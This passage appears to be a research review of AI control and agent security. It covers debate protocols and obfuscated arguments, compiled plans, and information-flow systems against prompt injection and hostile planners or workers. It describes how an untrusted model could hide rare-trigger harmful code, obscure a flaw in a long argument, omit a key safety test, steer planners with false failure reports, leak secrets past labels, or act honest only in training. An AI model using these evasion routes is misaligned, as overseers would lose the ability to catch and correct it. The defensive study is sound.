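2. **Syntax.** Other tools check that the code is well formed and handles the right types of data.
3. **Execution.** The code runs in a sandbox on test inputs, and the system checks that it finishes, copes with errors and returns output in the right form.
4. **Accuracy.** The system compares the output with known correct answers.

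If the code fails a stage, the model sees the error and tries again. Code that passes all four goes into use.

In one test, the system had to choose the right function for a plain-language request and fill in its inputs. It succeeded on 384 of 400 tasks (96 per cent). In the other 16, the code ran properly but gave wrong answers, which the accuracy stage caught before deployment. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens and running it took none, while asking a model directly took 552 tokens per request. The compiled version therefore used fewer tokens in total after about 17 requests, and 57 times fewer over 1,000.

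The second test used 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and badly scanned text. Code without a model got 20.3 per cent of the key fields right. When the fixed code called a model to read each field, it got 80.0 per cent right, the same as a model working directly.

These are good results for turning a person's plan into code, but they provide little evidence about plans that a model devises. The specification already describes the workflow, and Trooskens and colleagues list automatically splitting a general aim into steps as future work.

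Their example of an insurance decision shows how much the specification determines. A model reads a patient's notes and returns four facts: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood sugar figure, a body mass index (BMI), and whether earlier treatments failed. Code then approves the drug for anyone with type 2 diabetes, and for anyone with a BMI of at least 30 whose earlier treatments failed. The specification contains this rule and also requires the BMI to be between 10 and 100.

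The main program printed in the paper checks whether the blood sugar figure is plausible, but the decision doesn't use that figure. The program doesn't check the BMI. Unless another function checks it, the model could misread a BMI of 28.5 as 285 and cause a wrong approval. A reviewer can find this gap by comparing about 20 lines of code with the specification, which is an advantage of having the model write its code in advance. But no range check would catch a false "yes" to the diabetes question, and that answer alone is enough for approval.

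The security stage missed 5 of 20 programs with known kinds of vulnerability and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless ones. The tests did not include a model trying to hide harmful code, such as a function that does harm only on rare inputs. If the harmful behaviour appeared on one input in 100,000, 400 tests would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of revealing it. A company with a million requests a month would run into it about ten times in that month. Once somebody noticed, though, an engineer could reproduce the fault and find the line responsible, because fixed code gives the same output for the same input.

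### One wrong part in a hundred

The accuracy stage needs known correct answers. Without them, someone has to judge the work part by part, which gives a planner an advantage because it chooses the parts.

Researchers found this problem in AI debate, a method of scalable oversight in which two models argue before a less capable judge. One debater supports a claim by splitting it into smaller claims. The other attacks one of these, and they continue until the remaining claim is small enough to judge directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a large patch and an opponent who claims that one function returns a wrong value. Their argument narrows to which version of a software library the live system uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the patch.

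Debate works only if the opponent knows which part of an argument to attack. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, using physics questions that were hard for the judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knows the conclusion is false. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

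Suppose a planner defends a claim with 100 parts, all of which must be right, but one is wrong. If the opponent has no idea which one, it can do no better than choose at random. Checking five parts finds the error 5 per cent of the time, and the judge would have to check 95 parts to find it 95 per cent of the time. If each part splits into another 100 and only one of the resulting 10,000 parts is wrong, five random checks find the error 0.05 per cent of the time.

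The planner can arrange this without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic, which also works for a patch. To defend the false claim that the patch is safe, the planner picks a related statement that neither side can settle, such as "every account has a password". It then makes two claims:

- Every account has a password.
- If every account has a password, the patch is safe.

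If some account has no password, the first claim is false. If every account has one, the second claim is false, because the patch is not safe. Exactly one claim is wrong, but to find out which, the opponent would have to determine whether every account has a password, which neither side can do. The planner can split both claims again in a similar way, using new statements. After seven rounds of splitting, there are 128 claims, and only one is wrong.

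The judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check for a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when many parts are wrong. If an argument had 100 parts and failed only when at least 20 were wrong, five random checks of a failed argument would find at least one wrong part at least 68 per cent of the time.

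This evidence consists of worked examples from people arguing about physics, not a measured success rate. But the problem probably applies to plans too, since a planner also chooses how to divide the work. Questioning the planner may not help, because it may be unable to locate the flaw.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving, with a third colleague, first published a reply to this problem in June 2025. In their version, the opponent no longer has to find the error. It only has to estimate how likely each part is to be right. The model that makes the argument is the prover, and its opponent is the estimator. A debate works as follows:

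1. The prover says whether a claim is true or false, and the estimator gives a probability that it is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts.
4. The rules compare what these new probabilities imply about the claim with the estimator's earlier figure, and score both sides.
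5. The prover picks one part, and the process repeats from step 2 with that part as the claim. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

In a round with *k* more rounds to follow, the prover's reward is

*a*(*v* − *p*) / ρᵏ

Here *p* is the estimator's earlier probability, and *v* is the answer implied by its estimates for the parts. The prover sets *a* to 1 to mark *p* as too low, −1 to mark it as too high and 0 to mark it as about right. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. Suppose the estimator first gives a patch a 30 per cent chance of being safe, and the prover marks this as too low. If the estimator's figures for the parts imply 80 per cent, the prover gains 0.5/ρᵏ on average. If they imply 30 per cent, it gains nothing. The number ρ describes how sensitive the claim is to errors in its parts, and dividing by ρᵏ gives later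 rounds more weight. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's.

In the example with 100 parts, the estimator can say, without contradicting itself, that the whole claim is false, that exactly one part is wrong, and that each part has a 99 per cent chance of being right. Whichever part the prover picks will probably be right, so the estimate for it will probably be off by only one percentage point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by pointing out the gap, and very little by hiding the error.

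Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a debate with *d* rounds of splitting. First, an honest prover can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does. Second, for every prover there is an estimator, using comparable computing effort, that limits the prover's average reward to its share of correct answers times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, an honest prover can earn at least 1/64 on average. A prover that answers correctly 60 per cent of the time earns at most 0.6/64 plus the error against such an estimator, so training should favour correct answers.

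The first result assumes that the prover knows the right answer to every part and can find a stable way to split the claim. A split is stable, for a given ρ, if the whole has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each part has at most an ε chance. Suppose a claim depends on whether most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If 100 parts must all be right, ρ is 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each part could make the whole certain to be wrong.

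The second result doesn't require stability. If no stable split exists, an honest prover may lose, which makes the protocol less useful, but a dishonest prover still can't expect to gain by lying, so the protocol remains safe.

Several other conditions limit what the proof offers in practice:

- It covers the average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.
- It shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs this estimator needs the true answers, so nobody can run it.
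- The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 8 to the power of *q*, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. This is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten, so a claim with 100 parts would need several rounds of smaller splits.
- It assumes that the person who judges the last claim is right.

The first version also had an error in its main theorem, which three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected.

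Most importantly for anyone running an untrusted planner, this is a way to train models. The scores reward honest answers over many debates, but they don't show whether a particular plan is safe. A model that recognised it was being trained could also behave honestly during training and differently in use.

### Can a better debate handle fragile plans?

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen removed some of these limits in October 2026, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In their protocol, the first debater splits the claim into parts. If the second debater shows that the split is too sensitive to small errors, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the second debater picks a part at random, using probabilities that it calculates from the split.

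In their example, the first debater says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim. If fewer than half actually do, she must have wrongly counted at least a quarter of the papers she cites as support. One random check of those papers then has at least a 25 per cent chance of catching her, and 16 independent checks have a 99 per cent chance. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one wrongly counted paper is enough to overturn the majority, and a random check of the 50 has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The rules let her opponent reject this second argument without finding that paper.

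This protocol works on every question rather than only on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The number of debates needed grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is on the order of 1,000 debates. If every claim had 99 parts, reading the whole five-level argument would mean judging about 9.5 billion final claims.

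Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only query human judgements and has no information about how people reach them. Under those conditions, better rules can't solve the problem of fragile arguments.

The proofs therefore help least with plans in which every part has to be right, because a hostile planner needs only one flaw. A conclusion that rests on a majority of papers can survive a few errors, but one bad permission rule may be enough to open a website to strangers. For such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for the precise parts of an argument and debate for the rest.

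The experiments so far are mixed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a very small language model as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The models settled on uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses instead of learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and deny that small scale alone explains the failure. However, their estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training, so the result is weak evidence of what capable models would do.

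*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports more encouraging results for debate in general. When researchers trained a single model on mathematics with rewards from a language-model judge, the judge's scores kept rising while true accuracy peaked and then fell. Training with two debaters reduced this problem. Neither experiment tested whether debate can expose a sabotaged plan.

### Does delegating the plan defeat the purpose?

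One view is that an untrusted planner removes the reason for using fixed code, which was that the model never decided what the checks would look at. A planner influences what they look at even if code forces every check to run, because it decides what parts there are to check. It can put the risk where the trusted model is weakest, and trusted models are usually less capable, so they are likely to have weak spots. The problem of obfuscated arguments suggests that even an equally capable checker might miss the flaw. People can read a ten-step plan in a minute but may not foresee what it will lead to. Someone who understood the job well enough to tell a good plan from a bad one might have been able to write the program themselves.

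The opposite view is that a plan does nothing by itself, and every action it leads to still has to pass the reference monitor. If no permitted action can reach the customer database, no sequence of permitted actions can either, so the designer can limit the worst outcome without predicting the plan. Checking is also often easier than planning. An engineer who would never have guessed that the login fault was in a third file may still recognise a good repair to it. A model that only fills in steps can already write a subtle flaw into a patch, so the question is how much risk planning adds.

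A list of permissions is not enough to support this second argument. Suppose one step of a job reads customer records and another sends an email. A fixed program would never pass the records to the email step, but a planner could do so using only permitted actions. Information-flow control can prevent this. According to Qu and colleagues, one such system, CaMeL, fully prevents instructions planted in outside data from directing the agent's actions, and fully prevents data from going where the policy forbids.

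Qu and colleagues point out a kind of harm that CaMeL does not address. If an agent reviews a scientific paper that praises itself, the praise may make the review too favourable, even though the agent has used no forbidden tool and sent no data to the wrong place. They are concerned with outsiders who influence a model's judgement, but a hostile model could give the same biased review on its own, and the permissions would not stop it.

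The two sides mostly disagree about whether an engineer can specify the serious harms in code in advance. For an agent that repairs a login page, the engineer can specify many, such as leaking customer records or changing the live site without approval. The engineer can also test the finished page without relying on the planner's account of how the parts fit together. A confined planner probably adds modest risk in that job.

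An agent that plans the safety tests for a company's next AI model is a much harder case. It could leave out the one test that would reveal a dangerous fault and schedule 50 others that the model will pass. Every action would be permitted, and every test result would be accurate. Someone would need an independent idea of what the plan should contain to notice the omission. The objection to delegating the plan seems right here, because the choice of tests is the part of the work that most needs to be trustworthy.

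## Can a plan change during the work while code keeps the limits?

Code can check a whole plan before the work starts only if the planner already knows what the job will involve. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, built a set of ordinary requests for which no planner could know this. One is to repair a program that won't build, where each repaired error reveals another. Another is to report a company's quarterly revenue when the figure appears only on a web page for investors. A plan written in advance will finish such a job only if it happens to include the right steps and the right workers. (A worker is an agent that carries out one subtask.)

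A planner could add branches for surprises, such as searching the web if the figure isn't in the accounts, but it can only cover the surprises it predicts. It could also request every tool and worker that might be useful. Few surprises would then stop the work, but checking the plan would achieve little, because the plan would permit almost anything.

Agent software therefore increasingly lets the planner revise its plan as results come in. But the planner has to rely on the workers' reports of what went wrong, and those reports may be false or malicious.

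### How a worker can steer the planner

A worker that can't open an invoice might report that the file is damaged and that the planner should fetch a copy from a certain web address. The planner needs this kind of detail to repair the plan. But the worker may be hostile, or it may be passing on a prompt injection from the invoice, and the address may lead to a forged invoice. Facts and instructions arrive in the same text, and a language model can't reliably accept only the facts.

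The worker can do harm without extra permissions by getting the planner to give a harmful step to another worker that has them. Mallick and colleagues call this control hijacking. Having a model write new rules after each result wouldn't prevent it, because the text that misleads the planner could also influence the rules.

### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control relies on where data came from, rather than looking for suspicious wording as some filters do. When each piece of data enters the system, code gives it one label for whether the source is trusted and another for whether the content is secret.

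For example, a user asks an agent to summarise her spending and email the summary to her accountant, whose address is on the accountant's website. The labels might look like this:

| Data | Source | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Not secret |
| Her bank statement | Trusted | Secret |
| The accountant's web page | Untrusted | Not secret |
| A text that combines the statement and the web page | Untrusted | Secret |

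The last row follows a general rule that anything made from several inputs is as secret as the most secret of them and only as trusted as the least trusted. The email tool requires a trusted recipient address, so the code will refuse to use the one from the web page, even if nobody has tampered with it. The agent has to ask the user to type or confirm the address.

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes how a database could apply a simple version of this idea. Every row has a field that records whether someone has checked the row for malicious text. Rows written by users and agents start as unchecked. When an agent runs a query, the database leaves out any part of the answer that depends on an unchecked row. An agent that summarises a shop's products would therefore never read an instruction that a seller had hidden in a new product description.

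Labels also have to account for what a program's decisions reveal. If a program sends an email only when the user's balance is above $10,000, the email reveals something about the balance even if it contains only the word "hello". In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two exceptions to the protection that Qu and colleagues credit to CaMeL. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes that variable, so a program can leak a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its labels don't cover. Whether it blocks an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and 20 such facts are enough to identify any number up to a million.

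### A reader without tools

Labels work better if the planner never reads untrusted material, because reading even one untrusted web page would make all its later decisions untrusted. The programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. The planner sees the user's request and can call tools, but it doesn't read untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads that data, but it has no tools and can only return a value.

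A prompt injection on the accountant's web page could make the quarantined model return the wrong address but not send an email, and the address would still be labeled "untrusted". The same model can fill both roles, since the protection comes from what each call can read and do.

Some jobs can't proceed unless an untrusted value becomes trusted. Garby and colleagues describe an agent that asks a quarantined model to sort an incoming email into one of a few categories, then uses the category as the subject of its reply. After checking that the answer is on the list, the program can endorse it, which means changing its label to "trusted". With eight categories, the sender can influence at most three bits of the reply (log₂ 8 = 3). The sender could make a complaint look like a general enquiry but could not add a sentence to the reply.

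### What the noninterference theorem proves

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label, and proved a noninterference theorem about it. Noninterference means that data with one label cannot affect results that are supposed to be independent of it.

The theorem compares two runs of a program that differ only in data that an observer is not allowed to see. The observer will see the same results with the same probabilities in both runs, except that the hidden data may affect whether the program finishes. Changing the bank statement therefore can't change any result labeled "not secret", and changing the accountant's web page can't change any result labeled "trusted". The theorem uses probabilities because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt.

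Garby and colleagues also limit how much the exception can reveal. A program that always finishes reveals nothing about the secret. If a program fails to finish 2 per cent of the time, whatever the secret is, the secret can change the probability of any public result by at most 2 percentage points.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes and runs during the work. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, software that verifies mathematics. The agents run on the same code that the proof covers.

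The theorem leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Whether the program finishes.** A program that stops when it is about to break a rule may reveal one fact per run. An outer loop that keeps restarting the program can reveal more.
- **Endorsement.** An endorsed value counts as trusted even though untrusted data influenced it. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets, but there is no such guarantee for trust.
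- **Wrong labels.** If nobody marks the bank statement as secret, the program won't protect it.
- **Wrong answers.** The quarantined model can return a false value with the correct label.
- **The planner's intentions.** Labels record where data came from. A planner that has read only trusted material produces a plan with the label "trusted", even if the planner is hostile.

The researchers also built an agent called Randori in this language. Its planner revises its program in a practice world, where no untrusted data can influence the revisions, and runs the program for real only after it works there. The planner can make many corrections before the real work starts, but it can't use practice to discover facts that exist only in the real world.

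Attacks on Randori succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, Randori completed 75 per cent of the tasks, compared with 37.5 per cent for CaMeL with its policy checks on. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so both figures have wide margins of error. Even with its policy checks off, CaMeL resisted nearly all the attacks, which suggests that separating the planner from the data was enough to stop most of them. The test is therefore weak evidence about how much the label checks add.

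### SPA and the cost of a single plan

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) allows no revisions. For each request, its planner writes one complete plan using six kinds of step: fetching a stored result, using a tool, calling the quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and repeating. Code follows the labels through every branch before anything runs. If a step would break a tool's rule, the whole request fails, and the planner gets no explanation and no second attempt.

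This strictness prevents a planner from adjusting a bad plan until it passes. The plan can still respond to what happens, but only through branches the planner wrote in advance.

SPA can also use the results of earlier requests. In one example, a user asks the agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. The system stores the details with their labels. On Tuesday, the planner receives only a description of the details, such as their format and purpose, so text hidden in the invoice can't reach the planner. The system retrieves the details, with their original labels, only while the plan is running. In tests with several linked requests, later plans fetched the right stored result in 89.9 per cent of the cases where one existed.

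Switching on the label checks, however, reduced the completion rate on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. The number of successful attacks fell from 4 to 0 in 949 runs. Because attacks rarely succeeded even without the checks, the experiment measures the loss in task completion much better than the gain in security.

The checks rejected the plan in about 53 per cent of runs, typically because it passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Ordinary work often requires this. For example, paying an invoice requires the account number on it, and a correct number and a fraudulent one would have the same label. Girrens and Wang suggest that systems could avoid some of these rejections by labelling individual fields or by marking a value as trusted after a specific check. They used a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, and a stronger planner might find more plans that satisfy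 the rules.

### How Kaer revises a plan

Kaer, the system that Mallick and colleagues built, allows revisions but limits what the planner can learn from a failure. A model writes the plan, and ordinary code carries it out one subtask at a time. The user specifies which capabilities the task may use, such as reading files or searching the web. Every plan has to meet four conditions:

- Each worker offers the capabilities that the plan gives it.
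- The user has permitted those capabilities for this task.
- Each worker's output goes only to workers that may receive it.
- A later subtask uses the output of every subtask except the last.

During the work, a gateway stands between the workers and their tools and blocks any call that the current subtask doesn't permit. This follows the principle of least privilege. If a subtask fails, Kaer revises the plan as follows:

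1. The worker chooses one or more reasons from a fixed list. There are 13 reasons, including "input artifact absent" and "capability not granted". Workers can report 12 of them, and code records the other one when a worker returns nothing in time.
2. The planner receives these reasons with suggested repairs, but none of the worker's own text.
3. The planner proposes a repair made up of seven permitted operations. It can run a subtask again, change its instructions, permissions or worker, add or remove a subtask, or change which earlier results a subtask receives. Finished subtasks stay as they are.
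4. Code checks the revised plan against the same four conditions. If the repair needs a capability that the user hasn't permitted, the user has to approve it.
5. Work resumes with the revised plan. Kaer abandons the task if there are too many failures, or if the planner proposes too many unacceptable repairs in a row.

For example, if a file is missing, the planner can add a subtask that fetches it and pass the result to the subtask that failed. A worker that can name one or more of its 12 reasons can send 4,095 different reports (2¹² − 1). A hostile worker can therefore influence the planner somewhat, but it can't send the planner instructions in words.

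A worker that knows the list of failure reasons can falsely report the one whose usual repair suits it best, for instance one that gives it more of the earlier results. Mallick and colleagues accept that Kaer limits this manipulation but doesn't prevent it. Each false report counts toward the limit on failures, and the repair must still follow the rules about who may receive what.

### How well did Kaer work?

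To test Kaer, the researchers created Cintra, a benchmark of 14 tasks that require a change of plan. In five, a worker or tool is unreliable; in five, the necessary steps are unknown at the start; and in four, the location or format of the data is unknown. Cintra also includes 14 attacker objectives, which involve corrupting the work, exposing data, or making data or services unavailable. In each attack trial, the file-reading worker was malicious. For each combination of system and model, the researchers ran 70 trials without an attack and 820 with one.

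They compared Kaer with two other systems. Magentic-One has no special defences, and its planner reads every worker's reply before choosing the next step. ControlValve uses the same planner but restricts it with rules derived from the task before the work starts. These rules set which workers may act, in which order, and what instructions they may receive.

The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, including versions of Kaer and ControlValve with one feature changed.

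| System | Attack trials blocked | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% | 64.3% |
| Kaer with failure reports in free text | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| ControlValve without its rules on instructions | 42.2% | 75.7% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 91.4% |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of Kaer, which differ only in how a failed worker reports to the planner. When workers could write free text, 199 attacks succeeded, compared with 63 when they had to use the list. This is good evidence that free text gives workers a lot of influence over the plan.

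The list's effect on task completion is less certain. On this model, the list reduced completed trials from 52 to 45 out of 70. On a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kaer completed slightly more trials with the list than with free text (46 against 42). But the list clearly makes some tasks harder. For example, a worker that finds where the revenue figure is can't pass this on, because the list has no place for a web address. Kaer solved the same 8 of the 14 tasks with both GPT models and usually failed the other 6.

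ControlValve's rules often rejected workers and instructions that became necessary only during the work. Magentic-One's planner read everything, which let it complete far more tasks than either system but also meant it blocked only about a third of the attacks.

Kaer's advantage over ControlValve also depends on the model. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two systems blocked about the same share of attacks (79.9 and 78.7 per cent), but Kaer completed fewer tasks (41.4 per cent against 54.3). Workers running on this model often reported success when their work was wrong. Kaer revises a plan only after a worker reports a failure, so these errors did not trigger a revision.

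Most of the attacks that succeeded against Kaer relied on its code not examining the workers' output. When a worker reports success, the code passes its output to the next worker, which may obey an instruction in it. A malicious worker can also skip its work and report that it has finished. This attack succeeded in 34 per cent of trials against Kaer with GPT-5.6 Sol but never against Magentic-One, whose planner read the workers' replies. Hiding the workers' text from the planner protects it from manipulation but also keeps it from seeing signs that something is wrong.

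The researchers therefore added a model that checks each output. The checker can only accept the output or choose reasons from the same list, so even if a worker misleads it, the planner receives no free text. They tested the checker against a malicious worker that always reported success. The share of blocked attacks rose from about 87 per cent to 96.8 per cent on both GPT models, and the number of completed tasks changed little. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, completed trials rose from 29 to 38 out of 70.

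### APPA and the ways past a refusal

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose every step as it goes, while code checks each tool call. The code labels the whole conversation with a trust level and a list of people who may see its contents, and these labels can only become stricter. Once the agent has read a suspicious web page, the code treats everything the agent does afterwards as suspicious.

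Other systems may simply refuse the next sensitive action and leave the agent stuck. APPA's refusals come with a list of ways to continue that the system's owners have approved in advance:

- The agent can first complete a missing requirement, such as recording a legal review before it sends a contract.
- A person or another approved authority can allow that exact call once.
- An approved program can transform the data, for instance by removing personal details.
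- The agent can read the suspicious material in a separate branch of the conversation.

The branch option resembles the quarantined model. Before the branch opens a public bug report, the main conversation sets what the branch may return, such as a ticket number, a severity and a component name, but no free text. The system then discards everything else the branch read. A hostile branch could still report a critical fault as minor, so the owners have to decide whether to treat the returned values as trusted.

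Before a tool runs, APPA also works out what the labels would be after the call and checks those. This is needed for calls like one in its tests, where a tool reads a confidential file and emails it in a single action. A monitor that checked only the current labels would allow that call, because the labels would not reflect the file until after the email had been sent.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks, with three models. It completed 535 of 600 runs (89 per cent), and no attack succeeded. Versions with looser restrictions completed 90 to 92.5 per cent of runs, but attacks succeeded in 30 to 39.5 per cent. APPA's completion rate depended mostly on its branches and suggested remedies, which give the work ways to continue. With one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88 per cent of runs, compared with 56.5 per cent without branches and 35 per cent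 without suggested remedies. No attacks succeeded in either of these reduced versions.

The researchers designed Bench-Corp around APPA's own mechanisms, so a good result there is not surprising. On AgentThreatBench, which others created, APPA completed between 64.2 and 76.7 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. No attack succeeded in any of the 720 runs.

The three systems make different choices about when a plan may change:

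| | SPA | Kaer | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the plan can change | Only at branches already in it | After a subtask fails | After any step |
| What the planner learns from untrusted material | Descriptions of stored results | Failure reasons from a list | Whatever it reads, or fixed fields from a branch |
| What follows a refusal | The request fails | The planner proposes another repair | The model takes an approved way to continue |
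| Whether the designers trust the planner | Yes | Yes | No |

Their scores don't show which system is best, because the tasks, models and attacks were different. A 29 per cent completion rate on AgentDojo can't be compared with 64 per cent on Cintra. The comparisons within each study are more useful. SPA lost nearly half its completed tasks when it refused to let untrusted data influence important actions, while APPA shows that approved exceptions can recover much of the usefulness lost to strict checks.

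### What if the planner is the untrusted model?

Mallick and colleagues trust the planner and distrust the workers. A designer may need to assume the opposite, because planning is difficult and so tends to go to the most capable model. Some of Kaer's protections would survive this change, but others would not:

| Protection in Kaer | With an untrusted planner |
|---|---|
| The gateway blocks tools that a subtask doesn't permit | Still works, but the planner chooses what each subtask permits, up to the limit for the task |
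| Plans use only capabilities that the user has permitted | Still works |
| Outputs go only to approved workers | Still works |
| The user approves extra capabilities | Works if the user understands the request |
| Failure reasons come from a fixed list | Doesn't protect the plan, but limits what workers can tell the planner |
| Repairs use seven operations | Protects finished subtasks, but the planner can rewrite all the others |
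| Kaer limits the number of failures | Still works, but the harm may be in the first plan |
| Workers don't see the whole task | Helps the planner hide its aim |
| A model checks the outputs | Fails if it is the same model as the planner, as it was in the experiment |

Ordinary code enforces most of the surviving protections, using rules from the user or the system's owners. These protections limit which tools the plan can use and where data can go, but not what the planner tells the workers to do with those tools. The planner writes these instructions in plain language, and the four conditions don't cover their content.

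In the login example, a plan that changes the login page and never runs the tests could meet all four conditions. A designer could fix this gap with a rule like those in APPA, where code refuses an action until a record shows that a required earlier step succeeded. The engineer would still have to write the tests.

SPA has a different weakness against a hostile planner. Any value that the planner writes into the plan gets the same label as the user's request. In the accountant example, an address from the web page counts as untrusted, but an attacker's address that the planner typed into the plan would count as trusted. SPA's secrecy rule wouldn't necessarily stop the email either, because it depends on whether the email tool may receive secret data, and this task requires allowing that. It would still help that SPA doesn't give the planner a second attempt.

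APPA would handle this case better. Its labels include a list of people who may see the bank statement, so code can compare the list with the address and refuse to send the email, no matter who wrote the address. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a hostile model can't get past such a rule unless an approved authority can allow that exact call. The guarantee holds only if the owners wrote the rules and described the tools correctly.

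The experiments provide only limited support for using any of these systems with a hostile planner. Kaer's attackers were workers, and SPA's were outsiders who planted text. Half of APPA's runs come closer to testing a hostile planner, because the prompt encouraged the model to take shortcuts and obey instructions it found in the data. But the model was following an outsider's instructions rather than pursuing a harmful plan of its own. Kaer's figure of 92.3 per cent therefore does not apply to an untrusted planner. A comparable figure would require a red team to control the planner and count how often its harmful plans met the four conditions.

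Even APPA's proof covers only actions that need an exception to the rules, so it doesn't rule out a hostile model sending the right accountant a summary that leaves out half the spending.

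## How much usefulness does fixed orchestration cost?

Kaer and SPA completed fewer tasks than systems with looser rules, but both restrict their models in several ways at once. Measuring the effect of fixed orchestration alone requires changing only whether code or the model chooses the next step. Lwin and Kumar (2026) made this comparison in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*. They tested it on translating old software written in COBOL, a programming language that banks and governments still depend on but few programmers now know.

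### Translating COBOL

In both versions of the experiment, a model translated COBOL programs into Python. The programs averaged about 1,200 lines and came from a standard test suite. Its test cases have known results, so the researchers could run each translation and check it automatically.

Under fixed-code orchestration, code applied the model's translation, validated it and tested it in the same order every time, with a limit on retries. Under model-driven orchestration, the model chose which tools to use, how to respond to a failure and when to stop. The models, prompts, tools and programs were the same in both. Lwin and Kumar repeated each translation and used four measures:

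- **Accuracy** is the share of test inputs on which the translation gives the same output as the original program.
- **Success rate** is the share of runs that produce a program that works without errors and passes every test.
- **5th-percentile accuracy** is the level that a program's accuracy falls below in only 5 per cent of its runs.
- **Worst-tenth accuracy** is the average accuracy in the worst 10 per cent of a program's runs.

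| Model | Orchestrator | Accuracy | Success rate | 5th-percentile accuracy | Worst-tenth accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 0.964 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Code | 0.961 | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
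| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Model | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.934 |

Accuracy was at most half a percentage point higher when code orchestrated the work, but success rate was 1.6 to 3.4 points higher when the model did. Success rate is probably the more useful measure for a bank, because a translation that passes 97 per cent of its tests still needs repair. Of 1,000 translations with Claude, about 98 would need repair with code orchestration and about 82 with model orchestration.

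Fixed code can score higher on accuracy but lower on success because its failed translations got a smaller share of their tests wrong. Assuming every successful run had perfect accuracy, Claude's failed translations got about 35 per cent of their tests wrong when code handled the orchestration (0.034 / 0.098) and about 44 per cent when the model did (0.036 / 0.082). The pattern is the same for the other two models. This helps a programmer who has to repair the failed translations, but makes no difference if the company discards every translation that fails a test.

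Lwin and Kumar conclude that fixed code does not reduce translation quality. Their accuracy figures support this, but their success rates suggest a small loss.

It is hard to tell how much of that loss is chance. The paper gives no confidence intervals and doesn't state how many times the researchers repeated each translation. Its summary of the tests lists 382 programs. If the researchers had run each method once on a separate sample of that size, the difference in success rate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Claude's gap of 1.6 points could then easily be chance, and even Grok's gap of 3.4 points would not be conclusive.

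Using the same programs for both methods makes the comparison more precise. Repeating the runs also helps, but may add little information, because the 5th-percentile figures are close to the averages, which suggests that each program's result changed little from run to run. The gap went the same way with all three models, but that would happen about one time in four even if there were no real difference.

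The test counts are also inconsistent. The paper's totals are 9,006 passed tests for code and 8,986 for the model, but its figures for the separate parts of the suite add up to 9,084 and 9,029. Code is slightly ahead either way, but both discrepancies are larger than the 20-test gap between the published totals.

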